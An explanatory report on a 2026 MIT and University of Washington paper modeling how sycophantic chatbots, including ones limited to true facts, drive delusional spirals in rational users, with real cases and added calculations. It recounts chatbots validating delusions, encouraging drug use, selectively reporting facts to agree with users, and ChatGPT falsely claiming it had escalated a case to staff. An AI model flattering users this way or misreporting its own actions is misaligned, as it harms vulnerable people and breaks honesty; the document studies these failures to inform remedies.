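# Delusional spiraling with truthful but sycophantic chatbots in the MIT and University of Washington model

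## Delusional spirals, sycophancy and hallucination

Delusional spiraling is the growth of a person's confidence in a false belief over a long conversation with an AI chatbot. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user's statements. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who makes no errors of probability. When they limited the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which ones to report, fewer simulated users became almost certain of a falsehood, though some still did.

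Kartik Chandra, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington published the paper in February 2026. By then, the idea that flattery drives these spirals was common in the press and in politics. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear". The four researchers knew of no formal theory of how flattery would drive the spirals, so they built one and used it to test two proposed remedies: stopping chatbots from stating falsehoods and warning users about sycophancy.

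### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of Kashmir Hill's New York Times story, in May 2025 he turned to the theory that the world is a computer simulation. He had no history of mental illness. Within weeks, as Chandra and colleagues retell the case, he believed that he was "trapped in a false universe" and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* quotes messages in which ChatGPT called him one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them, and described ketamine as a "temporary pattern liberator". Torres took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived.

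Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT a question about pi. Milton (2026) describes what followed in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT praised the insight, and within days the two had a theory of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT then wrote that the theory had broken modern cryptography and urged Brooks to alert the authorities, so he wrote to the NSA and the Canadian police. He had doubts throughout. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, another reprint from the Times, reports that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times during 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time.

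Most of the claims that sustained Brooks's belief were false, and his theory had not broken any codes. But a few of the messages that encouraged him were true, or close to it. When he objected that he had never finished high school, ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. When he took the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked, which is fair as a conditional. Later he described the discovery to Gemini neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero. He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other, and by the end he no longer believed in the theory. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to improve how ChatGPT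 handles distress.

### What "AI psychosis" means, and how many cases there are

The press calls such episodes "AI psychosis". The term is not a formal diagnosis, as Harvard Gazette (2026) explains in a report on the psychiatrist John Torous's work, and it covers several different things. Clinical psychosis can include delusions, disordered thinking and hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there), but accounts of chatbot cases describe delusions far more often than the other two. Some journalists use the term even more broadly. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) also applies it to paranoid and suicidal spirals.

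Clinicians studying the subject tend to prefer narrower terms. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, write of "AI-associated delusions", persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together over sustained interaction. They also adopt a distinction between the chatbot as amplifier, which worsens an existing illness, and as catalyst, when symptoms appear in someone previously healthy. Torres and Brooks look like catalyst cases, as does the patient in Østergaard (2026), *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of heavy ChatGPT use, he came to believe that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. He entered a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a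 full-time job.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot caused any of this, since people in their twenties also have first manic episodes without chatbots. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, raised a similar objection to the Torres story. The Times had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT's answers fed Torres's delusions but, in Gruber's view, none that they caused them. A simulation cannot settle what happened to Torres, but it can show whether a chatbot's agreement is enough to produce a spiral in someone with no illness and no lapse of logic. Chandra and colleagues studied this narrower question and left aside other symptoms people report, such as withdrawal from friends.

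Their paper gives almost 300 documented cases, at least 14 deaths and 5 wrongful-death lawsuits. Those figures come from news reports of late 2025, and the numbers have since grown. The 300 cases were counted by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that collects accounts from users and their families. By June 2026 it had almost 450, from 31 countries, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the Observer newspaper, found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases by April. That total includes serious psychiatric harm as well as death, so it can't be compared directly with the five wrongful-death lawsuits. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

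None of these numbers is a rate, because people choose whether to send their stories to the Human Line Project and nobody knows how many do not. The closest figure to a rate is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects those signs, and the estimate would include people who were already ill before using the app.

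### How training on human ratings produces sycophancy

A chatbot's tendency to flatter doesn't have to be programmed in, because it can come from a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. The company then asks people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and it trains a second model to predict their choices. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot, over a very large number of practice answers, to give answers that the second model scores highly.

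Raters reward accuracy and clear writing, but they also reward agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choosing between two equally accurate answers picked the one that sided with the user 55 times in 100. The scoring model would learn to score agreement slightly higher, and training would push the chatbot to agree wherever that raised its score. Chandra and colleagues similarly explain that users often give good feedback to answers they find agreeable, and that they spend more time with agreeable chatbots. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

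On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot warmer and more likely to agree. When one user wrote of having stopped medication and left the family, the reply began "good for you", according to the Pulitzer Center. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that the model had been "validating doubts" and "fuelling anger". So the degree of sycophancy depends on choices in training, and a company can reduce it. The withdrawal did not eliminate sycophancy, though, since Brooks asked his question about pi afterwards, on 6 May.

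### Hallucination and its remedies

A chatbot hallucination is a false statement that the chatbot presents as fact. It is unrelated to the hallucinations that psychiatrists treat. Language models generate likely continuations of a text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Near the end of his spiral, Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI's staff. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that a real person was reviewing the case. According to Milton, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, knew that ChatGPT had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this.

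That message was both hallucinated and sycophantic, since it was what Brooks wanted to hear. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. A chatbot that invents the date of a treaty is hallucinating without pleasing the user. A chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example by telling a nervous investor about the three best quarters in a company's history and leaving out the other nine.

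Developers have several ways to reduce hallucination. The best known is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages relevant to the question in a collection of documents and adds them to the chatbot's input before it answers. The chatbot can then draw on those passages instead of relying on what it retained from training. Developers can also have the chatbot cite its sources so that readers can check them, or train it to decline to answer when it is unsure, on the view that "I don't know" does less harm than a confident guess. These methods address whether the chatbot's statements are true or supported, but they don't determine which true statements it makes.

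It was reasonable to hope that truthful chatbots would stop delusional spirals. Sycophantic chatbots often please their users by making up evidence, and a chatbot that could not do this would have had little support to offer Brooks after the first evening. Chandra and colleagues also set out a more general argument before testing it. A user who talks to a truthful chatbot for long enough sees a large amount of true information. The chatbot may favor some facts over others, but it can only choose from facts that exist, and chance might be expected to outweigh its influence. The user should therefore reach the truth eventually.

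### What a rational user does with a true fact

To test that argument one needs a precise account of learning from facts. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1:1 for a claim mean that it is as likely to be true as false, and odds of 3:1 mean a probability of three in four. When a new fact comes in, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of seeing the fact if the claim is true ÷ probability of seeing it if the claim is false)

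Suppose a diner starts with odds of 1:1 that a restaurant is good, and that 60% of a good restaurant's reviews are favorable, compared with 40% of a bad one's. The diner reads one review at random, and it is favorable. A favorable review is 1.5 times as likely if the restaurant is good (60 ÷ 40), so the odds rise to 1.5:1, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. A second favorable review would raise the odds to 2.25:1, or about 69%. If the second review were unfavorable instead, it would divide the odds by 1.5 and return them to 1:1.

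The hope about truthful chatbots rests on the fact that a hundred random reviews almost never mislead, though individual reviews often do. If the restaurant is bad, about 40 of the hundred will be favorable and 60 unfavorable. The favorable reviews cancel 40 of the unfavorable ones, and each of the remaining 20 divides the odds that the restaurant is good by 1.5, leaving the diner at roughly 1:3,300.

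If the owner chooses which reviews the diner sees, even a bad restaurant can always show a favorable one, since about 40 of every hundred reviews are good. The probability of seeing a favorable review is then close to 1 whether the restaurant is good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and the diner's odds should not change. A diner who takes ten of the owner's reviews for random draws will multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and end up about 98% sure that the restaurant is good. The reviews are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the diner is wrong to assume that the reviews were drawn at random. Bayes' rule requires some assumption about how the reviews were selected, because the probability of *seeing* a fact depends on who is showing it.

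Chandra and colleagues call a user rational, or an "ideal Bayesian", if she updates by this rule, even when her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. Torres's assumption was wrong. According to the passage of the Times story that Gruber quotes, he thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine with access to a vast digital library and did not know that it tended to agree with and flatter its users.

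## A chatbot limited to true facts and a user who trusts it

Chandra and colleagues tested whether limiting a chatbot to true facts would prevent delusional spiraling. They simulated a user considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but the user doesn't know this. She starts with 50% confidence in each answer and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds.

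### One round of the conversation

Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She doesn't give a probability. She says either that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing at random in proportion to her belief, so a user who is 70% confident that they are dangerous will say so in about 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question. The user does not see them. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
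3. The chatbot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbots differ only in the third step. Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has found two true headlines. One is about a large trial with no serious side effects, and the other is about a patient who went to hospital after an injection. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A *factual sycophant* picks the hospital story because it supports what the user said. If both headlines had been reassuring, the factual sycophant would still have had to report one of them, whereas a *fabricating sycophant* would have made up a hospital story.

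The researchers also varied the sycophancy rate, π, which is the probability that a given response is sycophantic. Otherwise, the response is impartial.

The user trusts the chatbot, meaning she assumes it chooses impartially which facts to report. This is her only mistake, and it is like that of a diner who takes reviews picked by the restaurant's owner for a random sample. Otherwise she reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) starts from the same assumption about a rational user.

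Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic* spiral if the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99% at any point in the 100 rounds. This threshold represents the confidence at which a person acts on a belief, for instance by canceling a vaccination appointment.

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with the impartial chatbot, but they still happened because a user will occasionally receive a long run of misleading facts by chance.

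With the fabricating sycophant, the rate was significantly higher than this baseline at π = 0.1 and rose with π until, at π = 1, half of all users became 99% certain of the falsehood. One half is expected at π = 1 because a chatbot that always fabricates gives the user no information about the world. She becomes certain of whichever answer she leaned towards early on, which is the wrong one for half of users.

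A fabricating sycophant both invents facts and matches them to the user's opinions, and either fault might cause the spirals. To separate the two, the researchers simulated a chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also caused catastrophic spirals, but the fabricating sycophant caused significantly more at every value of π above zero. By a calculation from the paper's settings, a chatbot that always invents facts, with each equally likely to support the truth or the falsehood, would lead about 23% of users to 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Matching the inventions to the user's opinions roughly doubles that share.

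The factual sycophant caused fewer catastrophic spirals than either fabricating chatbot. The spiral rate still rose with π, though "much more gradually", according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, and was already significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1.

The result comes from a simulation, although The Decoder's headline presents it as a proof. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes it more accurately. A simulation supports the claim that such spirals are *possible* almost as well as a proof would, because one clear example is enough. The distinction matters more for the rates, which depend on settings that the researchers chose arbitrarily but tried to keep plausible. According to PPC Land, the researchers report that all the rates fall if the user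 starts out more confident in the truth or if the threshold is stricter than 99%, but the pattern between chatbots stays the same.

### Why true facts can sustain a false belief

The model is simple enough to analyze without a simulation, and the analysis shows what causes the spirals. From here on, the calculations are this report's own, based on the paper's settings, unless a source is named.

The facts are as strong as the restaurant reviews were, so each misleading report multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5 and each accurate one cancels a misleading one. A user who starts at 1:1 needs odds of 99:1 to be 99% confident in the falsehood. Her odds are about 86:1 when misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 11 and about 130:1 when they outnumber them by 12, so a catastrophic spiral happens when the difference reaches 12.

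An impartial chatbot gives a misleading report 40% of the time. As with the hundred random reviews, the misleading reports are very unlikely to outnumber the others by 12 at any point.

The factual sycophant's reports depend on what the user has just said. If she voiced the falsehood, the chatbot can support her unless both of its facts point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore gives a misleading report 64% of the time. If she voiced the truth, it gives a misleading report only when both facts are misleading, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Write q for the user's confidence in the falsehood, which is also the probability that she voices it. Averaging over what she might say, and over sycophantic and impartial rounds, gives:

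probability of a misleading report = 0.4 + 0.24π(2q − 1)

When the user is undecided, q is 0.5 and the last term vanishes. In the first round, a factual sycophant is therefore no more misleading on average than an impartial chatbot, because it is equally likely to support the truth or the falsehood. Their effects differ once she leans one way. If a few misleading facts come up early, q rises, she voices the falsehood more often, and the chatbot has more occasions to support it. If the early facts are accurate, the same process pushes her towards the truth faster than an impartial chatbot would. The Decoder notes this polarization in the paper's results, with some users learning the truth quickly while others spiraled.

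For a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, q is close to 1 and the probability of a misleading report is about 0.4 + 0.24π. This exceeds one half when π is greater than 5/12, or about 0.42. Above that rate, misleading reports outnumber accurate ones while she holds the belief, so the conversation tends to strengthen it. For the fabricating sycophant, the probability is about 0.4 + 0.6π, which exceeds one half when π is greater than 1/6. A chatbot restricted to true facts therefore has to flatter two and a half times as often as one that can make things up in order to keep a false belief going.

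Chance eventually outweighs the chatbot's influence if the sycophancy rate π is below 5/12, but not if it is above. At π = 0.3, for example, most reports are accurate whatever the user believes, so even a user who is 99% confident in the falsehood will probably drift back to the truth if she keeps talking. She may have canceled the appointment by then, so spirals at low values of π still count. At π = 1, a user with the same confidence gets misleading reports about 64% of the time, and the longer she talks, the less likely she is to recover.

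When π is above 5/12, there is also a tipping point in the user's confidence in the falsehood. At π = 1, her beliefs tend to drift towards the truth if her confidence is below about 71%, and towards the falsehood if it is above that. An undecided user passes this point once she has received three more misleading reports than reports that point to the truth, which doesn't take especially bad luck. At π = 0.5, the tipping point is about 92%, and she has to receive six more.

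The lead of the misleading reports can be treated as a walk that moves one step up or down each round, with a catastrophic spiral occurring if it ever reaches 12. With no limit on the number of rounds, the chance of such a spiral with the factual sycophant is about 0.8% at π = 0, 1.3% at π = 0.1, 6% at π = 0.5 and 15% at π = 1. The paper's rates should be somewhat lower because its conversations stopped after 100 rounds. For the impartial chatbot (π = 0), this limit reduces the chance from 0.8% to about 0.7%.

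These figures fit the paper's report that the spiraling rate with the factual sycophant rises gradually and stays well below the fabricating sycophant's rate of one half. The difference at π = 0.1 could be statistically significant despite being so small. In 10,000 conversations, 0.8% is about 80 spirals and 1.3% is about 130, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size.

The user can go wrong even if every individual fact she believes about vaccines is true, because she gives the facts the wrong weight. Suppose that she has just voiced the falsehood and that the chatbot always flatters. A chatbot looking for a supportive fact would find one about 84% of the time if the falsehood were true and 64% of the time if it weren't, so a supportive fact should multiply her odds on the falsehood by about 1.31. She multiplies them by 1.5. A contrary fact means that the chatbot looked for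 support twice and found none, so it should count as two contrary facts and divide her odds by 2.25. She divides them by 1.5. She therefore overrates the facts that agree with her and underrates the ones that don't, even though she has no bias of her own.

The results are very sensitive to the user's starting belief, and the danger falls mainly on people who come to the chatbot already half convinced of something false. The people in the reported cases already had leanings on questions they had chosen themselves. Torres, for one, had taken up the idea that the world is a simulation before ChatGPT elaborated on it. If the simulated user starts out 77% confident in the falsehood, the chance of a catastrophic spiral is about 2.6% with an impartial chatbot and 57% with a factual sycophant that always flatters. If she starts at 23%, the chances are about 0.2% and 1%. If she starts at 12%, the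 factual sycophant is very slightly safer than the impartial chatbot (0.08% against 0.10%), because nearly all its flattery supports the truth. The reported pattern therefore holds for a moderate change in starting belief but not for a large one.

### What happens when the chatbot has more facts

In the model, the chatbot has only two facts to choose from each round. A real chatbot answering a question about vaccine safety can draw on thousands of studies and news reports, especially if it can search the web, and the more it has to choose from, the more likely it is to find something that suits the user.

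With k facts per round, the chatbot fails to find support for the falsehood only if all k point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 multiplied by itself k times, or 0.6^k. The value of π above which a strong false belief sustains itself becomes:

threshold = 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.6^k)

At k = 1 the denominator is zero, so there is no threshold. A chatbot with only one true fact has nothing to select from, so it cannot flatter. The threshold is 0.42 at k = 2, 0.26 at k = 3 and 0.19 at k = 5. As k grows, it approaches 1/6, the threshold for the fabricating sycophant. At k = 10 the chatbot lacks a flattering true fact only about six times in a thousand, so it would rarely need to invent one.

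The chance of a catastrophic spiral changes in the same way. The table lists this chance for a user who starts undecided, with no limit on the number of rounds.

| Sycophancy rate π | Factual sycophant, 2 facts per round | Factual sycophant, 5 facts per round | Fabricating sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 31% |
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 50% |

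With two facts per round (k = 2), limiting the chatbot to the truth removes about four fifths of the spirals at π = 0.5. With five, it removes less than a quarter. Much of the benefit that the paper found for truthful chatbots therefore comes from the choice of k = 2, which the researchers did not present as an estimate of anything. The paper's conclusion that truthfulness helps but is not enough holds for any value of k above one, but truthfulness may not help much on questions with a large and mixed body of evidence.

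The result also depends on how often each fact points to the truth, which the paper sets at 60%. If the figure were 55%, as it might be on a murkier question, the threshold at k = 2 would fall from 0.42 to 0.20, although the user would then need 23 more misleading reports than accurate ones to reach 99% confidence in the false belief. If it were 80%, a factual sycophant would need at least four facts per round to sustain a false belief, even if it flattered every time. So a truth constraint protects users best where the evidence is clear. It helps less with the sort of question on which many people in the reported cases spiraled, such as whether a vague new theory of numbers has merit.

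All these calculations, like the paper's, treat facts as equally strong. Real facts vary in strength, so a chatbot that finds only evidence against the user's view can still report the weakest item. For example, if a user thinks vaccines are dangerous and a factual sycophant finds two reassuring studies, it could mention the one with 40 participants and leave out the one with 40,000. The paper's model doesn't include this option, so in this respect it probably understates the effect of selection.

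### Later models with tipping points

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, also find a threshold, in a model with a quite different construction. They borrow their methods from physics and let belief change continuously instead of in rounds. They measure it by H, the logarithm of the user's odds on the delusion, so that H is zero when the user is undecided and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. Two influences act on H. The user's ordinary skepticism, with strength r, pulls it back towards zero. Feedback from the chatbot, with strength a, pushes it further from zero. The feedback is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. In the simplest case, where the user has no prior tilt either way:

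rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H

The hyperbolic sine, sinh H, is close to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large. If a is less than 2r, skepticism is the stronger influence at every level of belief, and any conviction fades. If a is greater than 2r, the undecided state is unstable, and a small initial tilt toward either side grows into a firm belief on that side.

Beliefs in this model level off, whereas in the MIT and University of Washington model a belief beyond the tipping point tends to keep strengthening for as long as the conversation lasts. Solving the equation shows that the user settles at about 90% confidence when a is twice the critical value, and at 99% when a is nearly eleven times the critical value. Skepticism also works differently in this model, returning the user to indecision rather than to the truth unless the researchers build in a tilt towards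 reality.

The model also includes evidence that the chatbot retrieves from the internet. A steady supply of good evidence lowers H and, if strong enough, can bring a user out of a settled delusion. With a factual sycophant, however, the evidence supports the user's current belief, in proportion to H. In the equation, this evidence adds to a and so strengthens the feedback. A user whom flattery alone would not have made delusional may become so when the chatbot also provides sources.

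Ghosh and colleagues conclude that making a chatbot use trustworthy sources works well against fabrication but less well against cherry-picking. They recommend countering cherry-picking by verifying that the sources are authentic. That seems a weak remedy, because a factual sycophant's sources are authentic. A user who looked up the hospital story would find that it had happened, but she would still need the trial that the chatbot left out.

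In Chandra and colleagues' model, the sycophancy rate π stays fixed throughout a conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction. This feedback speeds up the spiral, and sycophancy can emerge from the interaction itself. If real chatbots behave this way, a π that starts below the 5/12 threshold could rise above it during the conversation.

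These models make it less likely that the tipping point is an accident of one paper's settings. But they are not independent evidence that such tipping points exist in people, because they include the feedback as an assumption, as Chandra and colleagues' model does, and nobody has measured constants such as how much a user likes flattery.

### Outside sources, repeated facts and a user who never notices

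The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she also came across one random fact from a newspaper or a friend for every chatbot report, the rate of flattery needed for a self-sustaining false belief would double, from 5/12 to 5/6 of rounds, when the chatbot has two facts to choose from each round. With three outside facts for every two reports, even a factual sycophant that always flatters could not sustain the belief. If the chatbot had a very large stock of facts to choose from, it would take five outside facts per report to rule out a self-sustaining belief.

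Outside contact is therefore a strong protection in the model, and the reported cases fit this. Torres cut ties with his family as his delusion deepened, while Brooks gave up his theory after describing it neutrally to another chatbot. But people who spend hours a day with a chatbot may get far fewer than one outside fact per report, and they may not trust the ones they get.

*Teacher Knows It Best* extends the tipping-point model to a network of people who each talk to a chatbot and tend to conform to their neighbors. In simulations without any well-informed members, the network stayed stuck in the false belief. Ghosh and colleagues then made a small share of the best-connected people "teachers", who start out mistaken like everyone else but move steadily towards the truth and ignore pressure to conform. The average opinion eventually tips back to reality, and the paper derives a formula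 for how long this takes. If the teachers begin deep enough in the false belief, a few who learn quickly do better than many who learn slowly, given a fixed budget.

The assumption of fresh evidence is harder to assess, because it could make the model either overstate or understate the spiraling. The simulated chatbot draws new facts every round, whereas a real one returns to the same points. If the user recognizes a repeated point, her confidence doesn't rise and the spiral slows down. But if she mistakes each rewording for new evidence, very few facts are enough to sustain the spiral. A single misleading fact justifies raising her confidence from 50% to 60%, and the same fact in twelve different phrasings, each counted as new, would bring it past 99%.

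A simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper about combining reports from many AI agents, illustrates this kind of error. When several reports came from one source, a method that treated them as independent rapidly lost accuracy as the number of reports grew. The simulation assumes how the reports depend on each other, so it doesn't measure how often people make this mistake. A chatbot that can restate anything fluently still seems likely to encourage it.

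Chandra and colleagues' chatbot also has no memory. It responds to the opinion the user has just voiced, so if she expresses a doubt in the next round, it will support the doubt. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people and found that chatbots' delusional messages made further delusional messages from the same chatbot more likely. Added up over a conversation, this was the strongest of the four influences they estimated, ahead of the user's influence on the chatbot. A factual sycophant that stuck to its earlier position would keep selecting misleading facts when the user began to doubt, whereas the simulated one stops reinforcing her false belief at that point. It might equally stick to the truth if it had started there.

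The user never stops assuming that the reports are impartial. One could object that a rational person would notice something odd after 100 rounds of agreement. This objection is fair for the fabricating sycophant at π = 1, because a user who is certain that vaccines are dangerous should expect about 60% of impartial reports to support her, but 100% of the reports she gets do.

The factual sycophant gives a user much less to notice. With two facts per round and π = 1, 64% of its reports support a user who is certain of the falsehood, and she expects 60%. Over 100 rounds, chance would typically move the figure by about five percentage points, so she could not detect the difference even by counting carefully. The paper's assumption that she keeps trusting the chatbot is therefore quite reasonable in the case that matters most here. The assumption becomes less reasonable as the chatbot gets more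 facts to choose from. With five per round, 92% of reports are supportive, which a user who kept count would soon find suspicious, so the high rates in the table for five facts depend on her not keeping count.

The user could detect the chatbot's selection of facts more easily by checking whether its reports change with her opinions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest opening several separate conversations while nearly undecided, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the chatbot supplies evidence for opposite conclusions, it may be sycophantic. A user deep in a spiral almost never voices the opposite view, so she has little chance to see the chatbot support it.

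## The same chatbot and a user who has been warned

The second remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested was to tell users about sycophancy, whether through journalism, public service messages or warnings on the product. They modeled this with a simulated user who, unlike the earlier one, suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its responses, but not how often this one does so. She therefore has to infer both whether vaccines are safe and the sycophancy rate π from the same conversation.

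### Four levels of reasoning

The researchers built the warned user in four steps, in which each agent reasons about the one before.

Level 0 is the impartial chatbot, which takes no account of the user. Level 1 is the trusting user, who interprets every report as if it came from an impartial chatbot. Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which gives whichever report would most increase a trusting user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced. Level 3 is the warned user, who interprets every report as coming from a sycophantic chatbot with an unknown π. She starts by treating all values of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each report she revises her beliefs about π and vaccines together.

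In a simplified version, the user considers only two possibilities, that the chatbot is always sycophantic or that it never is, and thinks them equally likely. She tells the chatbot that vaccines are dangerous. The table gives the probability that the chatbot's report supports her.

| | Impartial chatbot | Fabricating sycophant | Factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|
| If vaccines are dangerous | 60% | 100% | 84% |
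| If vaccines are safe | 40% | 100% | 64% |

If the warned user suspects that the chatbot is a fabricating sycophant, a supportive report raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 53%, compared with 60% for a trusting user. It also raises her confidence that the chatbot is sycophantic from 50% to 67%. Ten supportive reports in a row would make a trusting user 98% confident that vaccines are dangerous. The warned user would stay almost exactly at 50%, because by then she is more than 99% sure that the chatbot would have supported her anyway. A contrary report keeps its full weight because a fabricating sycophant never contradicts the user, so the report must be impartial.

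Suspicion helps her less against a factual sycophant. If she knows the chatbot can report only true facts, the same ten reports leave her 94% confident that vaccines are dangerous, even though she is 97% sure that the chatbot is sycophantic. Her reasoning is correct, because a factual sycophant needs a supportive fact every time, and it would find ten in a row about 17% of the time if vaccines were dangerous but only about 1% of the time if they were safe.

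### Spiral rates for the warned user

In the full simulations with a fabricating sycophant, the warned user's estimate of π tends to end up close to the true value. If π is low, she takes the reports seriously and usually learns that vaccines are safe. If π is high, she discounts the reports, and her belief that vaccines are safe stays near 50%.

Catastrophic spirals are much rarer for the warned user than for the trusting user. The paper plots her rates on a scale that ends at 1.5%, whereas the trusting user's rate reached 50%. Her rate is still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It begins to fall at 0.6, because a chatbot that agrees so often is easier to recognize as sycophantic.

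A chatbot that invents facts at random generally misleads the warned user less than the fabricating sycophant does, but it misleads her more when π is 0.8 or higher. Its inventions don't follow her opinions, so she has trouble recognizing them, and at those rates she sees few real facts to compare them with.

Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies by pairing the warned user with a factual sycophant. Her rate of delusional spiraling was again lower than the trusting user's at every value of π, but it still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Spirals were also slightly more common for her with the factual sycophant than with the fabricating one.

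The researchers tentatively suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. The model's settings support this. If an undecided user voices each opinion half the time, an impartial chatbot will support her in 50% of rounds. A sycophant that always flatters will support her in 100% of rounds if it can fabricate facts, but in only 74% if it must be truthful. The excess agreement she could notice is therefore about half as large with the factual sycophant.

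The paper gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70% for π in leading chatbots, based on measurements Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. As π increases through that range, the warned user's risk from a fabricating sycophant is starting to fall, while her risk from a factual one is still rising.

Another, less worrying reason for the higher rate is that the warned user can still learn from a factual sycophant. Its reports remain informative even when it flatters every time (π = 1), but because they are imperfect evidence, they will sometimes mislead her by chance. A fabricating sycophant that flatters every time gives her no information about vaccines, so she learns to ignore its reports and isn't misled by them. The spiral rate includes the times she is misled but doesn't measure how much she learns.

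In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) ran into this problem when they used the same framework to test software that monitors a user's beliefs and intervenes. One version eliminated spirals completely, but only by holding the average user at 50% confidence, which they call a "trivial solution". They propose that an intervention should pass only if the average final belief is below 45% or above 55%.

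The warned user would fail that test with a chatbot that nearly always fabricates, although nobody could learn much from such a chatbot. The test is also flawed because an average confidence near 50% can mean either that nobody has learned anything or that users have split between the two extremes. With no intervention, 53.6% of Beaumaster and Schrater's users became more than 90% confident in the suspect belief, yet their average confidence was 54%. The paper lists this condition as a pass, although 54% is within the range that counts as failing.

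### Whether she knows that the chatbot is factual

Chandra and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the warned user in the combined test knows that the chatbot reports only true facts. They write that she is vulnerable "despite having full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy", and that this holds for factual sycophants too, which suggests that she does know. But when they describe her suspicions in detail, they include the possibility that the chatbot fabricates facts. A real warning might well not tell users whether the chatbot does this.

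Wrongly believing that a factual sycophant may invent its flattery probably makes little difference to a warned user's danger. Suppose that she is undecided and the chatbot always flatters. It agrees with her 74% of the time, so she concludes that its rate of flattery, π, is about 0.48. She then multiplies her odds by about 1.15 for a supportive report, instead of the correct 1.31, and divides them by 1.5 for a contrary one, instead of the correct 2.25. Both errors make her too cautious, so she learns more slowly but isn't easier to deceive.

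### How often an ideal Bayesian can be misled

The paper's title says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling "even in ideal Bayesians". An ideal Bayesian can be manipulated if she is wrong about her source, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes her as someone who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation".

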